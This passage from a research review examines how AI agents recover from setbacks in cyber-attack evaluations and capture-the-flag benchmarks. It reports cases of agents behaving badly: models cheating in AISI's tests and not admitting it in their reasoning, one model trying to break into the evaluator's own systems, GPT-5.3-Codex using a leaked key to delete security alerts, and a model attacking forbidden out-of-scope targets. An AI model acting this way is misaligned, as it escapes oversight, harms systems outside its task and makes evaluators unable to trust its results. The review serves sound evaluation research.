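| Nishizaka and colleagues | 24 in reverse engineering | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro | Three attempts | 14 to 19 solved |
| Fujiwara and colleagues | 28 in binary exploitation | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 | Three attempts of 60 minutes | 11 and 16 solved |
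| Bouchari and colleagues | 30 websites | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 steps for the two GPT models | 9, 19 and 19 solved |
| Rani and colleagues | 40 websites on one machine | Five, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 | Seven agents in turn, each with a small budget | 3 to 9 correct flags |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | 10 multi-step break-ins | Ten, mostly cheaper ones | 60 steps | 5% to 35% of checkpoints |

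Only Bouchari and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from one developer in the same harness. GPT-4.1 solved 9 of the 30 tasks at least once in three runs, and GPT-5 solved 19. The researchers plausibly attribute the gap to better reasoning and planning. But for GPT-4.1 they report only its success rate, number of steps, cost and running time, so the gap could come from fewer failed steps as easily as from better recovery.

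#### Sticking to a failed plan

Two researchers at Ricerca read the logs of every failed reverse-engineering task and grouped the causes. They had tested two of the agents both with and without a decompiler (a tool that translates a compiled program into more readable code), and the agents failed in 41 of the 120 combinations of task and set-up. In 26 of these failures, the researchers marked what they call plan persistence, which means the agent kept to an inefficient or wrong approach after repeated setbacks. They marked losing track of earlier evidence in 16, trusting a tool's output or an early guess too much in 13, and relying on familiar patterns that did not fit in 7. Some failures had more than one cause.

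The same agents could change course when the obstacle was obvious. If a program shut down when an agent tried to observe it, the agent often noticed and found another way to inspect it. Agents did worse with programs that contained false clues, because they tended to settle on an early misreading and explain away the evidence against it. In one case, Claude Code failed a task when it used the decompiler but solved it without the tool, because the decompiler's output had hidden details it needed. Kraishan found the same difference in everyday tasks, where agents noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values.

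Fujiwara and colleagues found both faults in binary exploitation. For each failed run, two experts identified the last stage the agent had completed. Claude Code found the flaw in 27 of the 28 programs and Codex in 26. But Claude Code got past a necessary middle stage in only 15 programs and Codex in 18. In that stage, the agent has to learn facts about the running program that the operating system deliberately randomises. Agents often tried to skip this stage and go straight to the final goal. In one case, the attack then crashed, and the agent had to redesign it from scratch and ran out of time.

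Other runs failed because an early step had silently damaged the program's internal state. Everything the agent tried afterwards failed without an error that pointed to the cause. In the example Fujiwara and colleagues describe, Claude Code never found the cause and kept retrying the same approach.

Fujiwara and colleagues also ran a small experiment on recovery. For eight of the hardest tasks, they gave each agent the logs of its own earlier failures and let it try again. The success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five tasks for the first time. The researchers attributed this to the agents correcting their strategy. Some improvement was likely anyway, because they had picked tasks on which the agents had just done badly. But a rise this large suggests that the logs contained useful clues that the agents had not used the first time. Each agent used the same model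 as before, but now had a record of what had failed and a fresh start, and either could have helped it abandon a bad plan.

Extra time helped as well. When Fujiwara and colleagues reran the unsolved tasks with 120 minutes instead of 60, the totals rose from 11 to 16 for Claude Code and from 16 to 23 for Codex. Part of that gain may come from having more attempts. In the reverse-engineering study, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved three tasks that neither of the other agents solved in any set-up, and two of these took it 135 and 253 minutes. The other agents' successes all took 59 minutes or less. ChatGPT may have recovered from more dead ends in that time, or it may just have been slower and better. The study gives no count of dead ends, so we can't tell which.

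#### Wandering off

Agents also make the opposite mistake of abandoning an approach that is working. Bouchari and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 had confirmed a way past a website's filter by step 31 but never used it. Instead, it spent most of its remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag, until it reached the 50-step limit. They call this habit of working through plausible but irrelevant possibilities "scholar-like enumeration". Successful runs took about 11 steps on average, while failed runs often reached the limit.

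They then added two more roles to the harness, both played by the same model. A planner explored the site and wrote a plan, and an evaluator could block an action and ask for a better one. When the agent failed, it now stopped after about 40 steps on average, and stopping earlier evidently lost it few or no successes. It still solved 19 tasks, and its successful runs rose from 45 to 53 out of 90.

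Some of these tasks were impossible with the tools the agents had. The agents recognised the flaw in all three tasks that involved running code in a visitor's browser, but they had no browser and failed every time. Another task required several actions at once, and the harness could only perform them one after another. Bouchari and colleagues distinguish such missing tools from gaps in reasoning, such as misunderstanding an online shop's rules. A study of recovery needs to make the same distinction, because an agent is right to stop when it can't repair a step with the tools it has.

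Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw a similar drift in longer break-ins. Most progress came in the first 20 of the 60 steps. After that, the agents tended to get lost. Some repeated the same failing commands, some started over several times and some gave up. The harness prompted the agents to reflect and make a new plan every five steps, but this apparently did not prevent the problem. Agents also rarely saved intermediate results on the machine, so they redid a lot of work.

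These are impressions from reading transcripts, without counts of how often each behavior occurred. The models also don't represent the best of 2026, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints. Grok Code Fast 1 used only 23 steps on average, which is further evidence of early stopping.

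#### Dead ends and giving up in CyberExplorer

Rani and colleagues found that agents took 2.6 to 4.6 times as many rounds of interaction on dead ends as on targets they solved. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 57 rounds on dead ends and 18 on solved targets, while DeepSeek V3 averaged 1,800 and 462. The researchers conclude that agents fail mainly because they persist with wrong hypotheses.

The ratio doesn't show that, because an attempt ends when the agent captures a flag. Failed attempts will therefore nearly always be longer, even if the agent drops every bad idea promptly. The "solved" label is also doubtful. It covers 22 targets for GPT 5.2, but the model submitted only six different correct flags, so some of those targets must have been counted as solved on the basis of wrong or repeated flags.

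The reasons agents stopped are more informative. GPT 5.2 gave up in a substantial share of cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly ran out of budget. So some newer models still gave up, despite AISI's result for A4 and B5. Codex often gave up in the *Reveree* tests too. The harness probably explains part of the difference from AISI's result, because agents could end an attempt themselves in CyberExplorer but not in AISI's test.

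CyberExplorer also tested whether a fresh agent can rescue a failed attempt. When one agent used up its budget, another took over with notes on what had already failed. After three failures, a separate critic model suggested changes of direction. Most models needed only the first agent for most of the targets they solved, and raising the budget or the number of agents did not consistently improve results. In one documented case, though, the fifth agent got stuck, the critic listed untried alternatives, and the sixth agent captured the flag with one of them. This was a recovery because no human helped, but the harness had kept the record of failures and prompted the change of approach, which a better model would do for itself.

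### Which older faults remain

Deng and colleagues listed lost context, invented commands and deadlocks among the main causes of failure in 2023. At the end of 2025, Nishizaka and colleagues still found lost context and something very like deadlock in the failures they analysed. Sticking to a failed plan is the most persistent fault in these studies. It appears in reverse engineering and binary exploitation, and in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some models now declare a task impossible or hand it to the user less often, but others still do so often. Basic tool use has improved a lot, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues no longer regard it as a main bottleneck, even for cheaper models.

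Newer agents could be much better than older ones at dropping failed plans, even if plan persistence still appears in most of their remaining failures. All these studies label failures, and a stronger agent fails mostly on harder tasks. In the reverse-engineering study, plan persistence appears in 63% of the failures but in only 22% of all 120 combinations. The researchers did not label the successful runs, so it is unknown how often the agents dropped a failing plan and then solved the task.

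Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, examined successes as well as failures. They ran seven models from 2025 or earlier on 50 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared a summary of each attempt with a human expert's solution and scored six qualities, including how thoroughly the agent gathered information and how well it adapted to the unexpected. Adaptability was much lower in failed attempts, while information-gathering barely differed. This suggests that agents that fail start well enough but then cope badly with setbacks. However, Claude could probably identify which attempts had succeeded, and may have given the others lower scores for that reason. Such a bias would less easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher for adaptability than Gemini 2.5 Flash despite solving fewer tasks (24 against 32).

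### When a captured flag is not a recovery

A correct flag after many failed steps does not prove that the agent recovered. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, at 240 public tasks. For each captured flag, two AI judges looked for the first action that exploited the target and checked whether the flag appeared after it. Depending on the task set, 62% to 87% of flags did, with Cybench at the low end. Counting only these flags lowered the models' scores by 17% to 23% and changed their ranking.

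Some of the remaining flags were exposed in files the agent could read. Another 127 first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these and remembered nine from its training. Recalling a flag therefore seems rare, but a model can also remember the steps of a published solution and carry them out, which the judges would count as a genuine attack. Security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with the judges on 93.5% of the genuine attacks and 86.7% of the others, so the percentages are a fair guide.

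Milner and colleagues also measured how directly each attempt moved through the stages of an attack. Genuine successes usually advanced steadily, though some went back to an earlier stage. The type of task affected the amount of backtracking about three times as strongly as the model did. All six models were among the strongest of their time, so older ones might differ more. Still, if agents change course more often in one study than in another, the most likely reason is that the tasks differ.

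Agents can also reach a flag by breaking the rules of the test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model analysed sometimes tried this in AISI's cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task, or doing something its rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut, such as looking up solutions online or attacking a system that is not the target. An AI monitor searched the transcripts for such attempts, and because it may miss some, AISI treats the figures as minimum rates.

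More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so cheating is unlikely to explain the general rise in scores. But models differed widely in how often they cheated and in what ways, which could distort a comparison between any two of them.

Cheating can look exactly like recovery. In both cases, an agent may fail a step, notice, switch to another approach and obtain the flag, so a researcher has to check whether the new approach solved the task or went around it. A researcher who relied on the agent's own comments to identify recoveries would miss many cases of cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

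AISI also has people review transcripts before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no case where undetected cheating inflated them. Most of the failure studies took narrower precautions. For instance, both Ricerca teams discarded runs in which an agent had looked at published solutions.

Persistence after a failure also needs scrutiny. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from a service on the open internet, which triggered a security alert. This attempt would have scored very well on the measures used for the older models, because the model never declared the task impossible or asked for help.

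## Reports from government institutes and developers before release

One model in AISI's transcript study refused to work in about 30% of its attempts. Refusals are less of a problem in tests before release, because developers often give testers a version of the model with some or all safeguards removed. These tests also provide the earliest evidence on each new generation of models. However, many of the reports come from the developers themselves and mix measured success rates with remarks about how a model behaved after a failure.

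### Two joint tests in late 2024

In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (since renamed the AI Security Institute), reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later, they reported on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 32 of them private and 15 from a public competition, and had experts rate the skill each one required. US AISI used the 40 Cybench tasks and allowed 100 messages per attempt, each with one tool call. Every model had ten attempts at each task. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

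| Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet, November | Best comparison model | o1, December | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |

The apprentice level corresponds to one to three years of professional experience. It had only 13 or 14 tasks, so each gap in that row amounts to about one task. The o1 report's summary gives o1 46% at this level, but the report's results section gives 36%, as does US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. On Cybench, o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three that no other model did, all in cryptography.

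US AISI also found that halving the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point, so the model rarely turned a failing attempt into a success late on. By contrast, o1 kept solving more tasks after the other models had levelled off. This is the best sign in either report that a reasoning model recovered better, but it is ambiguous because a long attempt may contain many repaired failures or just a long solution, and neither report gives counts of either.

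UK AISI then helped the upgraded Sonnet with three tasks it had failed on its own. Testers added hints to the instructions or stepped in mid-attempt to correct or guide the agent. On the hardest task, the model consistently found two of the three flaws, but none of the hints helped it complete the core of the task. On another, it failed to write a working attack even when testers gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code. On the third, it made a correct plan once it understood the task, but couldn't carry it out.

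The hints didn't close much of the gap on these three tasks, so the model seems to have had trouble carrying out a known solution rather than mainly lacking security facts. In such cases, a model can notice a failure and choose a better approach but still fail the task.

### What the o1 case says about reasoning training

The version of o1 that the institutes received often made errors when calling tools and formatting its output. Staff ran trial tests, adjusted the prompts, added simple mechanisms to help the agent recover from errors, and then ran the full set again. All the published results for o1 include these aids, so some of the recovery came from the harness, and the scores don't show how much.

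So a model trained to reason at length still needed outside help with some of the most basic failures an agent encounters. But a formatting fault in an early version is weak evidence of how well the model reasons, and US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version better adapted to using tools might perform better.

Some of UK AISI's tests outside security come closer to measuring recovery. In one, called Bugged Tools, the agent had to give a correct answer even when a tool it relied on was faulty. Each model made about ten attempts at 1,000 variants. The average success rate was 24% for o1, 73% for the earlier reasoning model o1-preview, 72% for the upgraded Sonnet and 60% for the older one. In a much smaller test, with five variants, the model had to identify another agent's mistake from the log of its attempt. o1 scored 40%, o1-preview 80%, the upgraded Sonnet 50% and the older Sonnet 40%.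 When the agent had to repair eight badly broken Linux machines, o1, o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet all scored between 34% and 36%.

These figures are evidence against the claim that reasoning training improves recovery by itself. One of the two reasoning models scored highest on the first test and the other scored lowest, and a model without that training matched the better one. Kraishan's small comparison of paired models, which found about equal recovery, is also evidence against it. The figures don't show that reasoning training did harm, because the tool-calling errors may explain o1's poor result with faulty tools.

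*Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* (2024) gives a more favourable picture. It tested how well o1-preview and GPT-4o could find flaws in a modified web server, and o1-preview succeeded more often and more efficiently, especially in the complex cases. But GPT-4o was also the weakest model in the institutes' Cybench tests, behind both versions of Sonnet, so a model can beat it without reasoning training.

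### How a changed harness can look like a better model

US AISI ran four models on the same Cybench tasks for both joint reports and adapted its agent in between, which allows an unplanned comparison of the two versions of the agent. The table gives the average success rate per attempt.

| Model | November report | December report |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5% | 29.8% |
| Older Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 26.2% |
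| o1-preview | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 21.0% |

In November, the upgraded Sonnet scored 1.2 points higher than its predecessor. A month later, the same upgraded model scored 3.3 points higher than it had in November, so the change between reports was larger than the apparent effect of Anthropic's upgrade. Other scores also rose although the models had not changed. On one web task, the older Sonnet went from four successes in ten attempts to all ten, and o1-preview went from six to ten. Some of this is due to chance.

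The upgraded Sonnet's results also differed between UK AISI reports, with 36% of the apprentice tasks solved in one and 46% in the next. If the two scores had appeared under different model names, a reader would probably have concluded that the second model was better. UK AISI had already noticed that its results were sensitive to the test setup. During the Sonnet test, scores rose after it repaired a Python tool that kept timing out and added the target's name to the instructions.

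Such repairs affect recovery in particular. If a tool times out needlessly, the agent faces a failure that it didn't cause and may be unable to diagnose. Once the tester repairs the tool, that failure disappears, and the agent appears to cope better in the transcript. Adding a mechanism that catches malformed commands has the same effect. Bouchari and colleagues deliberately produced a comparable effect by adding a planner and an evaluator to the harness around GPT-5.

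The problem is harder to spot when a developer releases a new model and a new harness together. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, also introduced a new kind of memory for Codex, the company's harness for coding agents. Codex used to summarize sessions that grew too long, and each summary could leave out why a fix had failed. Astra can now keep notes and search earlier parts of the session. An agent that can look up why a fix failed has less reason to try it again, and an older model that could keep such notes would probably have improved too. The 2023 models that Deng and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, and a written record also helped them.

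### How much help models needed in OpenAI's simulated networks

OpenAI's system cards show how much help models needed and how this changed between 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* introduced tests on two simulated networks. The larger one imitated a small online retailer, and the agent had to get from a first machine to sensitive data in cloud storage. The smaller one had only two machines. OpenAI ran 30 attempts on the larger network and 16 on the smaller one under each of three conditions. In the first condition, the agent received the goal and access to the first machine. In the second, it also received a rough plan, and in the third, it received part of the code for a solution.

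None of the five models solved either network without the code. With the plan, o3 and o4-mini got further into the retailer's network but got stuck at taking control of the web server. With the code, they got past that step and usually finished. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini struggled even with the code, and sometimes didn't read it properly. On the smaller network, o4-mini reached every milestone without help and failed only at the final step.

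These results show where the models stopped, but not how they behaved there. An agent might have got further by trying sensible variations or by knowing the right method from the start. OpenAI also warns that its milestones are a rough measure, because it left out some necessary steps that it couldn't detect automatically.

Ten months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that all four models it compared passed two scenarios with the same names. The oldest of these models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, dates from November 2025. Unless OpenAI had made the scenarios easier, models had gone from needing part of the solution to succeeding at least sometimes without it.

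By then the suite had 15 scenarios. Each model made 16 attempts at a scenario and passed if one succeeded.

| Model | Scenarios passed | Scenarios with a result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | 15 |

OpenAI reports a 47% pass rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which seems to count the four scenarios without a result as failures. Excluding them raises the rate to 64%, higher than that of two of the other models, but those four scenarios were new and probably hard.

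The pass rule also gives the same result to a model that succeeds once in 16 attempts and one that succeeds every time. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 81% chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Each attempt starts from scratch, so an agent that never recovers from a mistake can still pass if it avoids the fatal mistake in one attempt.

GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of the five, so those two passes may reflect luck rather than progress. OpenAI highlights the other three as real jumps in ability.

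In one of the three, the agent has to control a remote machine over an unstable connection, which takes a lot of guessing, checking and waiting. OpenAI calls GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that can do this reliably and sees it as a sign of stronger "long-horizon control and recovery behaviors". This is the most explicit claim about recovery in these system cards. The scenario is a good test of recovery because the connection fails however skilled the agent is, so even a model that makes no mistakes must deal with failed steps. But OpenAI reports only that the model passed, which means it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. It gives no success rate to support "reliably" and no count of interruptions and repairs.

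The second scenario requires the agent to find out that a server is running a modified program, get a copy and work out how to attack it. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them certain technical values specific to that program. GPT-5.3-Codex found everything itself. A model could hardly have memorised a custom program's values in training, so better investigation is a more likely explanation than more knowledge. In the third scenario, OpenAI intended the agent to look up a recent flaw online, but GPT-5.3-Codex had no web access and found the flaw by probing the service.

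One comparison in the card makes better recovery or planning more plausible. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, yet it passed four more of the long scenarios. If the skills needed for short tasks stayed about the same, the gain probably came from how the model linked steps or dealt with failures between them. However, a capture-the-flag task counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so the score could stay the same even if individual attempts succeeded more often.

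OpenAI also reports a small improvement on a test of flaws in web applications, from 87% to 90%, and describes the newer model as slightly less prone to errors. The test had 34 tasks with three attempts each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

### What testers saw models do after a setback

Testers' remarks about models changing approach are more informative than the scores, but they rest on much less evidence and don't show steady progress. UK AISI had the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a program to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. The model seemed to try a wider range of solutions than the comparison models, which tended to repeat themselves. However, it failed the task in every attempt and never tested its programs on a small part of the data. In the same report's tests of harmful requests, the model often explained why a tool was returning errors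 instead of trying something else.

Both remarks are about the same model in tests outside security, so whether a model switches approach may depend as much on the task as on the model.

Pattern Labs, an outside tester now called Irregular, ran o3 on 36 hacking tasks. The model solved 16 of 19 easy tasks, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It showed some strategic planning, but it sometimes failed to recognise its own progress, mistook a small setback for a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. Pattern Labs thought that this and other limitations contributed to its failures on the hard tasks. An agent like this notices errors but misjudges them, so more reasoning would help only if it led the agent to judge them more accurately.

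In early 2026, Irregular still had trouble with agents stopping early. GPT-5.3-Codex had up to 1,000 turns per task and the highest reasoning setting, but it sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. Irregular then restarted the session to make the agent continue. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the results don't show when the agent gave up, because a success after a restart counts the same as one without a restart.

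Scores on these tests are hard to compare across models because GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's Codex and the two older models ran in Irregular's own harness. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on network tasks, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It scored below both older models on finding and exploiting flaws. The document that contains OpenAI's remark about recovery also reports that GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, which tests, among other things, whether an agent can recover when the state of a system is not what it expected.

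Avoiding detection is the only skill that has hardly changed in Irregular's short tasks. The average success rate was 51% for o3 and 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for Astra, while success on network tasks rose from 29% to 100%. Irregular may have changed the tasks, so the flat trend could be a coincidence. But one would also expect a flat trend if better recovery from failed steps had driven some of the other gains, because an agent can retry a failed login but often can't undo an alarm.

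In one of OpenAI's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key that the test's logging service had exposed by mistake, deleted the alerts and captured the flag. This was a recovery, but it depended on a fault in the test. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model tried similar things without success, and the scenario counts as a failure. In another scenario, the model got a password through a leak in the same logging service. After OpenAI closed that leak, the model found the intended route.

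OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of recovery, one that relied on the model's memory. The test, ExploitBench, gives the model a known flaw in a browser component and credits it for turning the flaw into a working attack. In one task, Astra failed with its assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same component, built an attack on that and received full credit. OpenAI presents this as a sign that knowledge of old flaws had inflated the score. Better reasoning may have helped Astra recognize when to switch, but without the remembered flaw it would have had nothing to switch to. One case doesn't show how common such recoveries are.

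The same card states that OpenAI's reasoning models learn in training to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". This is a general description of the training method, without a measurement of either habit.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They could intervene for safety, but not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends, as a human partner normally would. Astra had up to 64 helper agents. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. Astra almost certainly abandoned many dead ends while working on unknown flaws for 29 hours without human guidance, but OpenAI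 doesn't report how many or how long Astra spent on them.

### What these reports can and cannot support

Early access and the removal of safeguards make these tests good at estimating what a model can do. Testers also look for faults in the agent before the final tests, which matters for recovery because a broken tool can stop a good model. However, early access also means a short testing period and unfinished models. US AISI and UK AISI stated that their o1 results applied only to the version they had, and their best evidence on faulty tools may reflect that version more than reasoning.

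Developers also change their tests as models improve, which interrupts the series of results needed to study recovery over time. OpenAI went from two simulated networks in April 2025 to 15 in February 2026. By September 2026, its list of automated hacking tests for Astra no longer included the simulated networks, so readers of these cards cannot follow any one network scenario from o3 to Astra. OpenAI had also retired its capture-the-flag tasks by then because newer models solved nearly all of them. OpenAI also changed one network scenario between models. It repaired the scenario after GPT-5.2-Codex revealed an unintended weakness, and GPT-5.3-Codex then failed the repaired version. The card's table lists the earlier pass under GPT-5.2-Codex, but its text attributes the pass to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

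Selective detail is a bigger problem for claims about behaviour than for scores. OpenAI explains at length how GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in three of the scenarios, but says little about what it did in the attempts that failed. Developers want their new models to look capable, and describing how a model overcame obstacles can help. But a high rating for hacking ability also has drawbacks for a developer. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

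That document also describes two tests that directly measure what a model does when it is stuck. OpenAI designed one after agents in a hacking test had broken into another company's systems. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting target outside the task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target in 56% of these tests (48% according to the launch announcement), and Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its permitted scope, so the result reflects restraint more than skill. But it makes Astra's successes after a failure somewhat easier to trust, because fewer of them are likely to be forbidden shortcuts.

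The other test begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked one of the agent's actions in an office task. The agent can stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command or try to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counts the last two as failures. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. Every model starts from the same kind of setback, which a fair comparison of recovery requires. But OpenAI used the test to measure obedience and did not report how often the agents found a permitted alternative that worked.

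## Simulated network attacks that need many linked steps

In OpenAI's blocked-action test, an agent faces one setback. An attack on a whole network can involve dozens, and the agent has to deal with each one without losing its overall plan. In late 2025, Irregular thought that models handled single commands well but that longer chains were an effective barrier to them. In its view, the models didn't keep an accurate picture of the whole network, so when one path closed they couldn't work out which condition to test next or where else to go.

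People were still correcting AI models' errors in real attacks. Irregular cites GTG-1002, a hacking campaign in which a skilled team used an AI model for much of the work. The team chose the targets, made the key decisions and routinely checked the model's output, which included reports of security flaws that didn't exist.

Irregular's account is a general judgement without counts, but testers can check what it implies. If newer models have become better at changing course, they should get further in simulated networks and improve more there than on single tasks.

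### Why one failure can end the attack

An agent that fails one capture-the-flag task loses only that task. In a network attack, each stage supplies something the next one needs, such as the login details for another machine. If the agent never gets those details, it can't attempt the later stages, however good it would have been at them. The chain formula given earlier quantifies this effect.

The effect of one failed step also depends on the design of the range. AISI arranges the steps of its older ranges in a sequence, so an agent that gets stuck must find another way to do the same step. Irregular builds CyScenarioBench from attack trees, which map the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires, so an agent can abandon one branch and still succeed by another. CyScenarioBench is therefore the better test of the weakness that Irregular described, while AISI's older ranges mainly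 test whether an agent can get past a particular obstacle.

Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents but builds new networks for them, so that a model can't rely on a remembered solution. Some scenarios include simulated employees who answer messages, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Irregular records when a model chooses the wrong branch, plans its way into a dead end, troubleshoots badly or misjudges the state of the network. A study of recovery needs this kind of data, but the published comparisons of models give only success rates, and Irregular considers its measurement of how errors accumulate to be coarse.

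### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company's network, which has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must get sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To do this, it surveys the network, breaks into machines, steals login details and takes a program apart to see how it works. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

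No model finished either range until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It couldn't finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had done so, according to AISI. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. (gentic.news, which covered AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, gives 2 of 10.)

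The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine completions about 18% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. Both checkpoints belong to the same generation, so any improvement presumably came from further training rather than a wholly new model, but AISI doesn't describe that training.

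The averages also give a rough idea of where attempts ended. The first checkpoint's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven averaged about 18, only two more than the average for Opus 4.6. If every step carried the same risk of ending the attempt, a model that finished 30% of the time would average about 18 steps overall and about 12 in failed attempts. Under the same assumption, Opus 4.6, with its average of 16, would be expected to finish about 22% of the time, but it finished none of its ten attempts.

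So the risk was probably not even. More likely, a few hard steps around the middle of the chain or later stopped most attempts, and Mythos Preview sometimes got past them. That could be recovery, with the model trying one method after another until something worked. It could also be that Mythos Preview knew how to do those steps and Opus 4.6 didn't. (An average can hide a wide spread, and ten attempts are few, so even the uneven risk is an inference.)

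AISI writes that when a model stalls, its progress curve doesn't show whether the model lacked the security skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. For example, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's single tasks, but in The Last Ones it kept pace only up to step 11, then stalled and ended up about level with the older Opus 4.5. Sustaining a long attack may be a separate ability, which GLM-5.2 had less of, or the next steps may have required a skill that the 70 single tasks didn't cover. AISI treats the comparison on ranges as the weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

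Recovery is easier in these ranges than in a real attack because nobody defends the network and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts, so it can repeat or vary a failed step as often as its token budget allows. That budget is large, at up to 100 million tokens per attempt, but in attempts of that length the harness condenses the earlier conversation, so an agent may lose its record of what it has tried, as in older versions of Codex.

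### Zero Energy

By the summer of 2026, The Last Ones also left models little room to improve. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it. AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges, and published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on December 1, 2026.

AISI planted weaknesses in the earlier ranges for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted route. Its security controls are also stronger. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months working on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. The agent is given only its objective, which is to gain administrative control of the research part of the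 network.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra to an unrelated infrastructure problem, so it doesn't count as a failure. The gap between the Astra models and Sol is too large to plausibly be luck. But twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model always succeeds, since one with a true success rate of 78% would get that result about one time in twenty.

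The models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, according to the AISI technical report quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI hadn't seen this in its ranges before and takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. Repairing a broken tool is a clear example of recovering from a failed step. Testing a hypothesis also requires noticing when the result contradicts it, which the agents in the Ricerca studies often failed to do.

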